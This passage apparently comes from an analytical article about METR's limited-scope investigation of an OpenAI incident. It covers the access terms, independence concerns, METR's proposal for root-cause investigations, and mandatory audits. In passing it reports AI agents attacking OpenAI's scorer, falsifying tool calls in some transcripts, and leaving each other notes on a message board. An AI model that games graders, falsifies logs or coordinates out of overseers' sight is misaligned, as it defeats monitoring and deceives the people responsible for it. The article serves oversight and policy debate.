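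The investigators' agreement covered only 26 June to 13 July. That left out the training runs in May where agents learned to leave each other notes, the team that saw them do it, and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned remedies. As a result, the investigators did not check OpenAI's account of the warnings, including the claim that leaders were unaware of the message board. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but they worked for the company and its lawyers.

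The investigators' dependence on AI companies' goodwill seems a bigger problem than the free computing credits, which they used for the investigation. METR needs companies to keep giving it access, and Wijk and colleagues write that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again. They acknowledge that this worry affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. METR took no money, but OpenAI decided what it could examine. A financial auditor is in some ways in the opposite position, because the client pays the fee but professional standards and the law largely determine what the auditor must examine.

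If METR had refused these terms, as one could argue it should have, the public would probably have had only OpenAI's account, since nothing obliged OpenAI to offer better terms. That account differs from the investigators' in important ways. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions, but the investigators thought it was mainly about the scorer. OpenAI also writes that none of the attempts it observed to falsify tool calls affected the logs its graders and monitors receive, but the investigators found falsified calls in about 7% of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two statements may refer to different records. Neither report reconciles them, and the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

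OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. After the investigators complained of gaps in their data, it invited them back twice and gave them far more transcripts. The investigators call the exercise an excellent precedent. It seems a good precedent for sharing raw evidence early, but a poor one for deciding what an investigation should cover.

### What METR wants next time

METR had published its own idea of a proper investigation on 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal. AI companies would log incidents systematically, and independent researchers would lead the investigation of the worst ones or at least review it in depth. The August investigation met some of these requests:

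| METR's proposal | What happened in August |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Read complete transcripts or inspect the test environments | They had about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 July or later |
| Interview staff | They spoke to nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar incidents | Outside the scope |
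| Judge whether the company's remedies address the causes | Outside the scope |

METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The August report fits the description of this narrower first stage, and it would be less open to criticism if a second stage had followed. The investigation METR proposes is also mostly about models. It would show how training produced the agents' behaviour, but finding out why the run continued after 27 June would require interviewing the on-call staff and their managers, and reading what they wrote to each other that day.

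### From voluntary access to required audits

Platformer points out that OpenAI did not have to publish this much detail, and it also let outside investigators in by choice. Public officials can sometimes compel a company to disclose more. CyberScoop reports that 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August calling for more details, and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. A subpoena can require OpenAI to hand over the kind of internal messages that METR's terms excluded, if anyone kept them, though the public may never see the response.

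The Medicare case shows how much the public can learn when there is a duty to produce documents. Because a senator asked for the government's correspondence, anyone can now follow OpenAI's email through Services Australia almost hour by hour. For the previous 29 days, when the matter was inside OpenAI, the public has Kwon's testimony. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

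In the United States, state legislation covers outside audits through SB 315 in Illinois and a registry of auditors in California. The White House accord with AI companies and the companies' pledges to embed outside evaluators are voluntary. A registry can help a company find an auditor, but the problem in July was that competent, willing investigators had no right to examine the events of May, the training data or management's decisions. A law that required an audit but let the company define its scope would leave the same gaps.

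Embedded evaluators could solve the separate problem of timing. METR reached its agreement with OpenAI 32 days after the alert of 27 June. An evaluator already working at the company could have questioned the advice to continue on the day staff gave it, if the evaluator received such alerts and could object to someone with the power to stop the run. Publication would need its own rule, because under the redaction terms that METR accepted, an evaluator could learn of a breach like the Medicare one in August and be unable to mention it until the company chose to disclose it.
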